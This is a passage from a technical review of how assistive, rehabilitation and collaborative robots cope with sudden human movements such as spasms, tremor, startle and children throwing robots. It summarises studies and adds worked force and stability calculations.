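The complete system fed 13 people who need help with eating. Nine could not lean forward for a bite, and three had unpredictable spasms caused by multiple sclerosis or a spinal cord injury. Participants generally rated the robot as safe and comfortable, and one woman's parents said it moved with her when she moved her mouth. This is the best evidence on feeding because it comes from the intended users, but it consists of ratings and comments rather than measurements of force during real spasms.

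Newer feeding robots do not always track the mouth continuously. *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2026) uses mouth detection to set the spoon's destination but does not cover continuous tracking, so a robot using this method depends on the person keeping still.

### Telling an intended push from a spasm

A person may touch the robot to guide it, bump into it by accident or push it during a spasm. Some older methods distinguish deliberate pushes from collisions by how quickly the force changes, since collisions are usually more abrupt. These methods could misclassify a deliberate push by someone with a tremor, because the force of that push also changes rapidly.

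Jenamani and colleagues' classifier uses force and camera data from the first 100 milliseconds of contact. They trained it on 3,072 contacts acted out by six people without mobility limitations. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed events and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87 for a person who was not in the training data. It fell to 0.72 on contacts from the 14 volunteers in the less controlled mouth experiment. Adding about ten examples of each type of contact from each volunteer raised it to 0.77. None of these scores includes people with real spasms, who might produce quite different signals.

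These errors have different consequences. If the robot mistakes a push of the tongue for a bite, it takes the food away before the person has eaten it. If it mistakes a spasm for accidental contact, it may keep driving the fork towards its goal while the head is moving. If it mistakes a spasm for guidance, it correctly yields, but may then store the wrong place for the next bite.

A robot that acts on whichever explanation is most likely ignores these differences. Let $p$ be the probability of a spasm, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of failing to yield to one, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of yielding unnecessarily. Yielding has the lower expected cost when

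$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a spasm is 50 times as bad as yielding for nothing, the robot should yield whenever the probability of a spasm exceeds about 2 per cent. It should also be fairly soft before it has classified the movement, because a head moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres during the 100 milliseconds the robot spends collecting data.

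### Dressing

While a robot pulls a sleeve up somebody's arm, the person may scratch an itch, lower a tired arm or have a spasm. The sleeve hides much of the arm from the camera, and it can pull on the arm even if the gripper never touches the person. Many dressing robots have relied on the person to keep still. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) states this assumption, although its robot tries to keep the force on the arm below a limit.

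In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the person keeps still. They first trained a neural network in simulation with still arms, because available simulators could not model cloth on a moving arm well enough. They then adjusted it using 192 real dressing attempts with eight people who moved their arms. The network receives camera data and the force at the gripper. Force is useful because the camera may miss a slight bend of the elbow under the cloth that makes the sleeve catch.

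The main experiment had 12 participants aged 21 to 39 and 264 dressing attempts, of which 168 used the new method. Participants waved, scratched their heads, took out a phone or made other movements, including one they improvised. The researchers chose large movements to stand in for tremor, spasticity (muscle stiffness after damage to the nervous system) and changes of posture, but they do not report including anyone with a motor impairment.

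On average, the robot covered 85 per cent of the arm's length with the sleeve. It covered 86 per cent when people improvised movements, but only 60 per cent when they lowered their arm. Some of them pulled the sleeve and gripper down hard, and in one failure the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. Participants rated the new method significantly better than a purely visual one for success, force and comfort. Their ratings of how well the robot coped with arm movement did not differ significantly between the two methods, which is disappointing because coping with movement was the new method's main purpose.

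The robot took about one second per step, so a tremor of five cycles per second would repeat five times before the next step. Impedance control, which makes the arm yield like a spring, therefore has to handle the tremor. If a taut sleeve moves 2 centimetres with the hand, a gripper with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre pulls back with 40 newtons, and one with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre pulls back with 4 newtons. Hao and colleagues ended any attempt in which the force exceeded 18 newtons.

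Holding the gripper still at that point would leave the sleeve tight. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) offers three responses to a snag: pause and ask the person for help through a chatbot, change the path to free the cloth, or abandon the task safely. Asking for help suits somebody who can speak and control their arm. During a spasm, the robot should first loosen the sleeve by moving with the arm or letting go of the cloth.

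*Dressing in Motion* (2026) also trains its robot on demonstrations in which the person's arm stays still, but monitors how the arm moves during dressing. It describes earlier work as limited in adapting to human movement in real time.

### Rehabilitation

Rehabilitation robots often have to move limbs with spasticity. *Robotic systems for upper-limb rehabilitation in multiple sclerosis* defines spasticity as resistance that increases with the speed of stretching and is caused by an overly strong stretch reflex. A spasm is an involuntary contraction of one or more muscles, and it may begin while the robot is not moving.

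This difference may explain why researchers disagree about what the robot should do. *Overview of the role of robots in upper limb disabilities rehabilitation* says the robot should stop automatically during a spasm to avoid straining the muscle. Stopping ends the stretching, and a spastic muscle's resistance gradually fades while the robot pauses. But if the muscle contracts by itself, a brace that holds its position makes the limb work against the motors, so the robot should yield within the joint's safe range. If the patient is standing, something else must support their weight before a leg brace goes limp.

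Crea, Cempini and colleagues (2017), in *Phase-II Clinical Validation of a Powered Exoskeleton*, tested a robot that yields to the patient's arm with 17 stroke patients, whose average age was 71. The robot bent and straightened the elbow at 20 degrees per second, slowly enough to make stretch reflexes less likely. A spring in its drive measured the torque and absorbed some of any sudden load. If the torque exceeded 7 newton-metres while bending the elbow, or about 5 while straightening it, the robot switched to aiming for zero torque and let the arm move freely. At a cuff 25 centimetres from the elbow, 5 newton-metres is a force of 20 newtons. If the software failed, a mechanical clutch would disconnect the motor at 35 newton-metres.

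Each patient had ten sessions, usually of 45 minutes. The robot ran for more than 120 hours in total without any reported injury or breakdown. But 11 of the patients had no measurable spasticity at the start, and the other six scored only 1 on a scale that goes up to 4. The study is therefore good evidence that the exercise is safe for patients with little or no spasticity, but weak evidence about violent spasms.

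*Research on Safety and Compliance of a New Lower Limb Rehabilitation Robot* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing a sudden movement, but its only subject was a healthy person who pushed abruptly against a leg robot. When the force in either measured direction exceeded 2 newtons, the robot moved with it until the force fell below that level, then stopped so that a clinician could check the patient. The controller sampled every 150 milliseconds, so a spasm could build up considerable force before the robot reacted.

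Earlier detection could help. *An Identification Method for Upper Limb Spasticity Based on IDATC* (Fang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) identifies moments when changes in the arm's acceleration diverge from changes in the outside torque. These moments closely matched peaks in the spastic muscle's electrical activity. The researchers chose and tested the alarm threshold on the same data, so its high score may not hold for new patients.

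Compliant hardware can yield to a sudden movement without waiting for an alarm. *Hybrid Analytical and Simulation-Based Approach for Workspace Verification* notes that air-powered drives can absorb sudden spastic contractions because the air compresses. A soft drive still needs mechanical stops, since a strong contraction could otherwise push the joint too far.

Trials often leave out the people most likely to test these protections. Most studies of robot rehabilitation for multiple sclerosis exclude people with spasticity, according to *Robotic systems for upper-limb rehabilitation in multiple sclerosis*. *Robot-Aided Systems for Improving the Assessment of Upper Limb Spasticity*, a review of 28 studies, concludes that researchers still need to develop and standardise ways of keeping patients safe while a robot moves their limbs.

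Prolonged contact can also injure people without any sudden movement, so a robot that responds well to every spasm can still slowly harm a patient. Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2020), in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, reviewed 50 studies of stationary robots that help people practise walking. Between 8 and 13 per cent of the 985 participants had a device-related problem, most often sore or damaged skin from cuffs, straps or the harness. The worst injury was a broken shin bone in a patient with low bone density, who complained of knee pain after completing 18 sessions. The researchers who described the case reported no unusual event that could have caused it. Bessler and colleagues point out that nobody has defined safe limits for the pressing and rubbing forces of continuous contact.

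### Can the robot and the person shake each other?

When a robot and a person are attached, each reacts to the other's movements, and these reactions can build up into a growing oscillation. Passivity rules this out if it holds for both of them. Let $F$ be the force of the robot on the person, $v$ the speed of the point where they are joined, and $E_R$ and $E_H$ the energy stored in the robot and in the person's limb. The robot can only deliver energy that it takes from its own store, and the limb can only store energy that it receives:

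$$\dot E_R \le -Fv, \qquad \dot E_H \le Fv$$

Adding the two gives

$$\dot E_R + \dot E_H \le 0$$

The total stored energy cannot grow, so neither can the oscillation, and friction normally makes it die away.

A relaxed limb is roughly passive, but active muscles add energy. A steady push doesn't usually cause an oscillation. A delayed reflex can, because the muscle may still be reacting to the limb's old position after the limb has started to move back. As a simple model, treat the reflex as a spring of stiffness $k$ that responds after a delay $T$, and suppose that the limb moves back and forth with amplitude $A$ and angular frequency $\omega$. If the robot and limb together have damping $b$, the energy gained in each cycle is

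$$W = \pi A^2\,(k\sin\omega T - b\,\omega)$$

The first term is the energy from the reflex and the second is the energy lost to damping. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre and an oscillation of five cycles per second, the oscillation grows unless the damping is at least 9.5 newton-seconds per metre. If a spasm makes the reflex four times as stiff, the damping must be at least 38 newton-seconds per metre.

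Stiffening can also make the contact unstable if the robot reacts late. Suppose a robot under admittance control yields by 1 millimetre for every newton it measures, after a short delay. If a relaxed hand has a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, that movement changes the force by 0.3 newtons, so each correction is smaller than the last. If the person tenses and the stiffness rises to 1,500 newtons per metre, the same movement changes the force by 1.5 newtons, and the corrections grow. Designers can prevent this by making the robot respond more slowly, but then it also yields more slowly to a spasm.

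A tremor pushes on the robot rhythmically, and it moves the robot most when its frequency is close to the robot's natural frequency. If the gripper and hand have a combined moving mass of 2 kilograms and the controller's stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre, they naturally oscillate at about 5 cycles per second. With damping of 10 newton-seconds per metre, a tremor at that frequency with a force of 2 newtons would move them by about 6 millimetres, compared with 1 millimetre for a steady push of the same force. More damping or a different stiffness would reduce the shaking. A robot tuned on relaxed volunteers may therefore perform poorly with somebody who has a tremor, even though it has no fault.

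*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining energy limits with explicit force limits. Energy tanks can stop delays or an overly strong controller from causing a runaway force, but they do not remove the energy that a person's muscles supply.

### Learned contact and ContactRL

Most safety research on learned robot movement treats contact as a failure. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, December 2025) instead trains a robot to touch people gently as it takes a small object, such as a screw, from somebody's open palm.

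The robot learns by trial and error in simulation. It earns a reward for reaching the object and for keeping the contact force low, and loses reward if the force exceeds 50 newtons. The reward also encourages smooth movement and smaller steps near the hand. When the researchers rewarded only reaching, 52 per cent of simulated attempts exceeded the force limit, compared with 0.2 per cent when they used the full reward. With the full reward, the robot succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts, compared with 56 per cent for the better of two established learning methods.

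For real handovers, the researchers added a shield that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. They used a mass of 0.93 kilograms, which gives a maximum speed of

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.30}{0.93}} \approx 0.80\ \text{m/s}$$

Twelve healthy people took part in 360 handovers with five objects. The force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons in all trials and below 7 newtons in 95 per cent of them. This is encouraging for gentle, planned contact.

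The trials included no deliberate sudden hand movements. Mulkana and colleagues told participants to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands slightly to help the robot pick up the object. In the simulation, the hand was a flat plate whose position changed between attempts. The learned controller receives the hand's position but not its speed, so a single reading does not distinguish a still hand from one moving towards the robot.

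The shield also guarantees less than the researchers claim. They say limiting the energy keeps the force below 50 newtons. But the spring model used for robot speed limits, with ISO's mass and stiffness for a free hand, predicts about 130 newtons at 0.80 metres per second, even with the researchers' low figure for the robot's mass. The measured forces were probably small because the robot slowed before contact. If the hand jerks towards the gripper at 1 metre per second, the relative speed can reach 1.8 metres per second, which raises the predicted force to about 300 newtons. The shield would not intervene, because it limits only the robot's speed.

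Mulkana and colleagues suggest extending ContactRL to dressing and bathing. Before that, researchers could have a machine jerk a dummy hand during the grasp, which would test sudden movement without putting anyone at risk. Such tests would also provide useful training data. Zhang and colleagues report that recordings of failures and near misses during contact are scarce, and see this as one reason safety lags in robots controlled by large vision-language-action models.

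## Can a robot's own motion provoke sudden human movement?

When a person's hand jerks during a handover, the robot may be the cause. An arm that rushes towards a person can make them flinch, and one that changes course without warning can make them step the wrong way. Several of the tests in earlier sections replayed recordings of people who were not reacting to a robot, so they could not include these reactions. Designers can prevent some of these reactions by changing how the robot moves.

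Even if the robot keeps to its speed limit, a flinch can increase the force of an impact by adding to the relative speed. Suppose the 10-kilogram robot from the section on force limits moves at its permitted 1.36 metres per second. If a free hand jerks towards it at 1 metre per second, the predicted peak force rises from 280 to about 490 newtons.

Startle and surprise can both cause sudden movement. Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang or an object rushing at the face. Surprise is a response to an event that contradicts what the person expected. A warning should help more against surprise than against startle, since people still blink at a bang they know is coming.

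### The Expectable Motion Unit

Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2022) used these reactions to set a limit on robot speed in *Expectable Motion Unit*. In their experiment at the Technical University of Munich, a robot approached 29 adults at varying speeds and distances, and coders judged whether each person showed startle or surprise. The researchers used the share of approaches that provoked a reaction to estimate how likely involuntary motion is at a given speed and distance, and it is more likely when the robot approaches fast and close.

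The Expectable Motion Unit uses this estimate in reverse. The designer chooses the highest acceptable probability of involuntary motion, $p_{\max}$, and the robot looks up the highest speed that respects it at the current distance. In simplified form, the limit is

$$v_{\lim}(d) = \max\{\,v : p(v,d) \le p_{\max}\,\}$$

where $p(v,d)$ is the estimated probability of a reaction at speed $v$ and distance $d$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at some distance 10 per cent of people react to an approach at 0.25 metres per second and 30 per cent to one at 0.5. If the probability rises evenly in between and the designer accepts 15 per cent, the robot may move at 0.31 metres per second. It repeats the calculation as it moves and slows down only if its planned speed is too high. The researchers combined the unit with the safe motion unit, which limits speed using injury data, so the robot has to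 respect both limits.

They tested the result on 11 adults with a limit of 15 per cent, and report that it avoided involuntary motion in five out of six cases. At 5 centimetres, one coder counted reactions in 19 per cent of approaches, above the limit. Part of the difficulty is that coders have to judge whether a twitch counts as a reaction.

Eleven people are also too few to confirm a limit like this. A robot that startles 30 per cent of people, twice the permitted share, would still have about a one in nine chance of startling no more than one of 11 people if it approached each of them once. Approaching each person several times helps less than it seems to, because people who startle easily will keep doing so and others may get used to the robot.

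A limit of 15 per cent is also rather generous, because a robot that approached a worker 100 times in a shift could provoke 15 reactions and still comply. Most would presumably be harmless, but the unit does not estimate how far or in which direction a startled person moves, so it cannot give the probability of an injury.

Slowing down delays the robot, but it can sometimes avoid the delay by taking a different route. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version from the same research group that chooses path and speed together, so that the arm reaches its target as quickly as the limit allows.

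### Predictable motion and legible motion

The Expectable Motion Unit accounts for only speed and distance, but people also react to where a robot seems to be going. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if it reveals the goal early to an observer who doesn't know it.

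Both can be written as probabilities. Let $g^*$ be the robot's goal, $s$ the situation, $\xi$ the robot's path in $N$ steps, and $p_H$ a model of what people expect. Then

$$\mathcal M_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{N}\log p_H(\xi \mid g^*, s), \qquad \mathcal M_{\text{leg}} = \frac{\int_0^T w(t)\, p_H(g^* \mid \xi_{[0,t]}, s)\,dt}{\int_0^T w(t)\,dt}$$

The first formula scores how probable the whole path is, given the goal. The second averages, over the movement, the probability an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing the path up to time $t$. The weight $w(t)$ falls with time, so an early correct guess counts more than a late one.

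The two can conflict in a single reach. Suppose two cups stand 60 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one 10 centimetres left of the centre line and one 10 centimetres right of it, and the robot is reaching for the right one. Suppose also that observers fit the noisily rational model from the section on prediction, with path length as the cost and $\beta = 0.2$ per centimetre, and at first consider both cups equally likely targets.

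| Path to the right-hand cup | Distance right of centre, halfway (cm) | Path length (cm) | Probability given to the right-hand cup, halfway (%) | Probability of the path, relative to the straight one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5 | 61 | 65 | 1 |
| Bent slightly outwards | 15 | 64 | 85 | 0.53 |
| Bent far outwards | 40 | 92 | 96 | 0.002 |

The straight path is the most predictable, but when the robot is halfway along it, an observer is still quite unsure which cup it is heading for. A slight outward bend makes the goal much clearer and adds only 3 centimetres to the path. However, somebody who already knew the goal would find the bent path about half as likely as the straight one.

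Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found in studies with novice users that, beyond that point, the path confused people and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent. The model still rates the widest bend as the most legible because it includes only two cups as possible goals, whereas a real observer may conclude that the robot is heading for something else or has broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the path may stray from the expected one.

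Showing a robot's goal through its motion helps only if the person needs to know that goal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) tested this with people and a robot passing each other in a hallway. When the robot's motion showed which side it would pass on, people committed to a side earlier. When its motion showed its destination instead, they stayed unsure until late in the approach, much as they did when the motion wasn't designed to be legible. Two of the strategies that signalled a side also adapted to the person, and people moved more smoothly with these.

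These results concern understanding and coordination, and it is less clear whether legible motion also makes people feel at ease. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which legible motion improved comfort and perceived safety. But *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023) found no significant effect of legibility or speed on the comfort of first-time users working close to a robot. Their comfort depended on how much the robot's workspace overlapped with theirs. This does not contradict the Expectable Motion Unit findings, because comfort is different from startle, but it suggests that keeping the arm out of a person's space may improve comfort more than making its motion legible.

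### When the safe manoeuvre is the startling one

An emergency stop or swerve lowers the risk of a collision, but it is abrupt and could itself provoke sudden human movement. If contact is imminent, the robot should still brake. It is harder to decide how to handle unnecessary stops, and a worst-case safety shield triggers many of them.

Suppose an abrupt stop startles one person in ten, and one startled person in twenty hits the robot arm as a result. Then 0.5 per cent of stops lead to contact. If this contact is as harmful as the collision the stop is meant to prevent, stopping abruptly reduces the risk only when the chance of that collision without the stop is above 0.5 per cent. This threshold depends entirely on the first two figures, which are invented.

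Shilon, Shevtsov and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Unexpected Cobot Movements on Human Stress Levels*, tried to measure how people react to unexpected robot movements. Their robot arm wrote sentences on paper and occasionally stopped mid-sentence, returned to its starting position or moved suddenly towards the participant. Sensors recorded how well the participant's skin conducted electricity, a sign of arousal. But the only two participants were the experimenters, and only 9 of the 166 recorded segments contained a surprising action. The researchers concluded that they could not test their hypothesis.

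The evidence about how safe people feel is better. In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction* (Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues, 2022), 48 adults sorted and screwed in small parts while a lightweight robot arm moved cubes across the same table. In one version, the arm followed a fixed path and slowed or stopped when the person was in the way. In another, it continually replanned its path to go around them. In both versions, the arm kept enough distance to stop in time.

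Replanning cut the average time per cube from 20.0 to 11.8 seconds, but participants ranked it as less safe on average than the fixed path (2.77 versus 2.15, where 1 was the safest of four versions of the robot and 4 the least safe). This fits the idea that people prefer a robot that slows down where they expect it to be over one that keeps changing course. But the replanning robot also moved faster at times, which could explain the ranking equally well. Neither the questionnaires nor heart rate showed a significant difference between these two versions.

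The remaining two versions slowed down further when the participant's heart rate rose. On the fixed path, this made people feel slightly less safe, with an average rating of 4.08 out of 5 instead of 4.31. Tusseyeva and colleagues suspect that the extra slowing caused more frequent stops, which made people nervous. If so, a robot that stops when a person is afraid may increase that person's fear.

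Comments from people who met a robot dog also suggest this. In *Safe Spot* (2024), some participants found the robot's sudden changes of direction threatening, and one thought people might be scared because it sometimes stopped and sometimes kept walking. None of these studies measured how often an emergency stop makes a person jerk, so the size of the effect that matters for collisions remains uncertain.

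Braking gently makes a stop less abrupt but takes much more room. The robot in the earlier distance example needs a gap of 0.89 metres from a walking person. If it braked at 1 metre per second squared instead of 3.3, it would need 2.36 metres, mostly because the person keeps walking while it slows. A sensible compromise is to start slowing gently at the longer distance and brake hard only if the person suddenly speeds up.

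A robot's path also affects how surprising its motion is. SARA shield's failsafe trajectory brakes along the path the robot was already following, so only the timing of the stop is unexpected, whereas a swerve also changes the direction. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that fallback behaviour be simple and recognisable, and that motion become more predictable as the robot becomes less certain about people. They allow for lights and sounds where motion doesn't make the robot's intent clear, though a sudden warning sound could itself startle someone.

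### Do people get used to the robot?

People seem to get used to a robot quickly. In Tusseyeva and colleagues' experiment, the average safety rating rose from 3.91 in the first four-minute session to 4.27 in the second, whichever version came first. This rise was larger than the difference between the fixed-path versions with and without heart-rate slowing. Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues also found strong habituation when a robot repeatedly approached people (*Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety*, 2023). They advise that a robot move very defensively the first time it encounters someone new to robots.

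Deliberate training has less support. Shilon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which hands-on training reduced involuntary motion. But in *The influence of an interactive user training on perceived safety in HRI*, Exeler, Nertinger and colleagues (2023) compared 16 people who had half an hour of training with 14 who had none. They found habituation, but no significant effect of training on perceived safety. Without a control group, habituation would look like a benefit of training. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

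It is less clear how long habituation lasts. Tusseyeva and colleagues found no significant difference between the 14 participants who often worked with robots and the 34 who did not. In *Safe Spot*, people who had met the robot dog in person rated it slightly less safe than people who had only seen it in videos (3.3 compared with 3.5). Getting used to an arm over half an hour may therefore be a poor predictor of how somebody will react to a different robot next month.

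Workers who are used to a robot's ordinary movements may still be startled by an emergency stop, since a well-run robot rarely makes one. After months of smooth handovers, a worker may sit closer and pay less attention, so the first hard stop could surprise them more than it would have on the first day. Pagliarani and colleagues think that the most important case to study is a user who has come to trust a robot too much after many routine handovers, and that single-session experiments cannot capture this case.

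### Whose reactions do these models describe?

Kirschner and colleagues estimated their probabilities from 29 adults and validated them with 11. Tusseyeva and colleagues' participants were healthy students and employees of one university in Kazakhstan, aged 18 to 38. Nertinger and colleagues found that sociodemographic factors had no significant influence on reactions, and take this as a sign that the Expectable Motion Unit generalises. This is weak evidence, because only 29 people took part in the experiment without the unit and 15 in the experiment with it. If half of 29 people startled at 20 per cent of approaches and the other half at 40 per cent, a comparison using one approach per person would usually miss the difference. Hamad and colleagues, from the same group in Munich, call for a larger study with a broad range of ages and experience.

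A model fitted to adults cannot show how often a child would startle. A child might be more easily frightened than an adult by a fast arm, or might find it funny and grab it.

A person with strong sensory sensitivities who cannot bear the whine of a motor may recoil from a slow arm a metre away. Speed and distance may therefore be the wrong variables for predicting that person's reaction, and the Expectable Motion Unit has no input for noise. (The next section covers autistic children's responses to robots.) Hamad and colleagues note that jerky or oscillating motion can be uncomfortable or even hazardous for people with spinal cord injuries, so for them smooth motion is a safety requirement in its own right.

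Testing one person's reactions, instead of relying on an average, would underestimate how they react on first meeting the robot, because they would get used to it during the test. To be 95 per cent confident that the person startles at fewer than 15 per cent of approaches, designers would need 19 independent approaches in a row without a reaction, but the person's growing familiarity with the robot would mean the approaches were not independent. For a child who frightens easily, it would be kinder to start with a slow, distant robot and let it speed up or come closer only while the child stays comfortable.

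## What is known about autistic children and physical contact with robots?

Autistic children mostly meet robots in therapy and at school. Therapists use small social robots to help them practise imitation, eye contact and joint attention (paying attention to the same thing as someone else). Researchers report that many autistic children take to robots readily, perhaps because a robot is simpler than a person. At a specialist nursery where teachers and volunteers used the humanoid robot Kaspar, children took part for more than 16 months on average.

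Many of the robots used in therapy with autistic children are little more than toys, and therapists want children to touch and pick them up. A light toy with weak motors can hardly hurt a child by itself, so research on physical harm has focused on what happens when a child hits, shakes or throws it.

Autistic children vary widely in how they respond to touch. Burns, Seifi and colleagues (2020), in *Getting in touch with children with autism*, drew up six requirements for a touch-sensing robot companion and checked them with 11 autism specialists. The specialists described some children who seek touch and others who avoid it, so the same pat from a robot could please one child and make another pull away.

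Autistic children also differ in how they move, and some flap their hands or rock while others do neither. Researchers who put acceleration sensors on the wrists and torsos of six autistic people could recognise these repetitive movements with 81 to 99 per cent accuracy.

### How common is aggression?

Estimates of aggression among autistic children depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count. Kanne and Mazurek (2011), in *Aggression In Children and Adolescents with ASD*, analysed parents' reports on 1,380 autistic children and adolescents aged 4 to 17. Of these, 68 per cent had at some point been aggressive towards a caregiver and 49 per cent towards somebody else, while 56 and 32 per cent currently were. Alhaddad, Cabibihan and Bonarini (2018), in *Head Impact Severity Measures for Small Social Robots Thrown During Meltdown*, cite the survey but give only the 68 and 49 per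 cent figures, and do not say that these cover the child's whole life so far.

The surveyed families had joined a North American research project that accepted only families with a single autistic child, so they were not a random sample. Parents also rated the aggression from mild to severe, so the 56 per cent includes children who may never have hurt anyone.

*Aggressive behavior problems in children with autism spectrum disorders* (Hill, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2014) reports a lower figure from a stricter measure, a standard questionnaire used with 400 autistic children at a clinic in Oregon. One in four scored in a range that only about 2 per cent of children in general reach. However, the questionnaire also counts temper tantrums and verbal aggression, and families who attend a clinic may have more problems than those who don't. The paper lists earlier estimates from 8 to 68 per cent.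 The highest tend to come from studies in which researchers simply asked parents whether their child was aggressive, and nobody knows how parents of non-autistic children would answer the same question.

*A Longitudinal Study of Aggression in People with Autism* followed people with autism or other developmental disabilities and found no significant difference in aggression between the two groups. Overall, 54 per cent showed some aggression at age 2, 69 per cent at age 9 and 42 per cent at age 18. Designers of a robot for a school that teaches children with many kinds of disability would therefore learn little about the risk of rough handling from an autism diagnosis alone.

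Bronsard, Botbol and Tordjman (2010), in *Aggression in Low Functioning Children and Adolescents with Autistic Disorder*, studied 74 autistic young people with intellectual disabilities. In the same month, parents reported aggression in 34 per cent of them at home, and day-care staff reported it in 58 per cent. Staff saw 32 per cent throw objects without aiming at anybody, compared with 19 per cent at home. Parents and staff each reported that only 7 per cent attacked people with objects.

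The young people's scores for throwing objects at home and at day care were almost uncorrelated. Bronsard and colleagues suggest that group activities and demands at day care may have been harder to cope with, or that staff tolerated less than parents did. If the setting made the difference, a therapist can't assume that a child who is gentle with a toy at home will be gentle with a robot in a busy classroom.

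The behaviour occurred most often when the autistic young people were frustrated, and they were often anxious or excited just before it. When a nurse took blood from 64 of them, 15 bit, slapped or pinched somebody, while none of the 115 typically developing participants did. Bronsard and colleagues think the typically developing participants could talk about their fear or distract themselves, whereas two-thirds of the autistic group did not use spontaneous phrases. They add that the difference may be due to intellectual disability rather than autism.

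Physical aggression is also more often a reaction than a way of getting something. *Subtypes of Aggressive Behavior in Children with Autism* covered 60 children, of whom 35 per cent showed mainly reactive physical aggression, 13 per cent mainly proactive, 19 per cent both and 32 per cent none. A teacher interviewed for *Specialised Teachers' Perceptions on the Management of Aggressive Behaviours* described a child who picked at other people's scabs after picking at their own, and said such behaviour can happen "without any malice". Designers should therefore mostly prepare for a child who is overwhelmed, and check whether the robot is contributing to this.

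### What happens if a child throws a robot?

Alhaddad and colleagues studied how badly a small robot could hurt someone if a child threw it at their head during a meltdown, a loss of control caused by being overwhelmed. In the tests, an experimenter threw a dummy robot at a model head, and no autistic children took part.

The robot dummy was a 3D-printed plastic figure about 18 centimetres long that weighed 0.55 kilograms. The model head it struck weighed 3.1 kilograms, like that of a child aged 3 to 6, and hung from wires in a frame. The head was made of hard plastic and clay under 2 millimetres of silicone skin. In 15 trials the dummy swung into the head on a rope, and in another 15 the experimenter threw it from a metre away at 2.5 to 8 metres per second. The researchers took these speeds from a study of children throwing tennis balls. Since the dummy weighed nearly ten times as much as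 a tennis ball, most young children would probably throw it more slowly.

| Measure | Highest value, swung on a rope | Highest value, thrown | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head Injury Criterion | 8.6 | 7.1 | About 1,060 for a 50% chance of moderate injury |
| Average acceleration over the worst 3 milliseconds (g) | 21.5 | 18 | 60, the European crash-test limit for a child passenger |
| Peak acceleration (g) | 23 | 19 | 66 for a 25% chance of mild brain injury |

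The highest values came from a swing at 5 metres per second, not from the fastest throw. A swinging robot always hits with the same part, but a thrown one tumbles, so different parts can strike the head. This apparently explains why throws at around 4 metres per second scored anywhere from 0.11 to 2.8.

The Head Injury Criterion stayed low because a light robot cannot accelerate a head for long. If the 0.55-kilogram robot hits the head at 7.5 metres per second and doesn't bounce, the two move off together at only 1.1 metres per second. For a steady acceleration of $a$ (in multiples of $g$) lasting $T$ seconds, the criterion reduces to

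$$\mathrm{HIC} = T\,a^{2.5}$$

An acceleration of 23 g for 3 milliseconds gives a score of 7.6, close to the highest measured. A score of 1,060 over the same time would require about 166 g.

The criterion does not include the shape of the object or the area it touches, so a smooth ball and a jagged piece of plastic could get the same score. The difference was visible on the artificial skin, where most of the damage was less than a millimetre deep, like a graze, but a few cuts went right through the 2-millimetre layer. Alhaddad and colleagues class these cuts as wounds that would need medical care. They report no cuts deeper than 4 millimetres, but the 2-millimetre layer lay over hard plastic and could not have shown any. The robot also broke during the tests, and some of the cuts may have come from its exposed edges.

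The other concern was subconcussive impacts, which are too weak to cause a recognised concussion but which researchers have linked to problems with memory and thinking. Earlier studies associated them with peak accelerations of 6 to 46 g, with a median of 19 g. Most of the test impacts fell within this range, and two reached or exceeded the median. A single such impact may do no lasting harm, but repeated ones are more worrying, and a child who bangs a robot against their own head could produce many in a few minutes. Alhaddad and colleagues list this danger, along with hitting and kicking, but tested only throws.

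The researchers may have underestimated the risk of broken bones. They put the chance of a facial fracture at 0.6 per cent, based on a peak force of 91 newtons. However, they measured that force in a separate test at only 2.15 metres per second, because the sensor in the forehead had missed some of the impacts in the main experiments. By Newton's second law, accelerating a 3.1-kilogram head at 23 g takes about 700 newtons. The fracture formula they used gives a risk of about 44 per cent at that force.

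That figure is probably too high. The formula assumes a blow to the cheekbone or upper jaw, and a real face is softer than a plastic head with a thin skin. But the two estimates are so far apart that the tests do not rule out fractures. Even 91 newtons is more than the 65 that ISO/TS 15066 allows against an adult's face, so a slow throw could well hurt.

### Can a robot recognise rough handling?

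A robot that detects a child hitting or shaking it could alert the therapist or respond to the child. In *Recognition of aggressive behaviors of children toward a social robot* (Alhaddad, Cabibihan and Bonarini, 2019), the researchers put a small computer with an accelerometer into a stuffed robot, a stuffed panda and a toy truck. Five adults then hit, shook, threw, dropped and picked up the toys. A neural network learned to distinguish these actions using about 25 successive accelerometer readings, which take nearly a second to collect.

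The researchers tested the network on other recordings of adults and on four children without autism or a similar condition. They told the children a story to prompt each action, for example that the robot was asleep and needed to be shaken awake.

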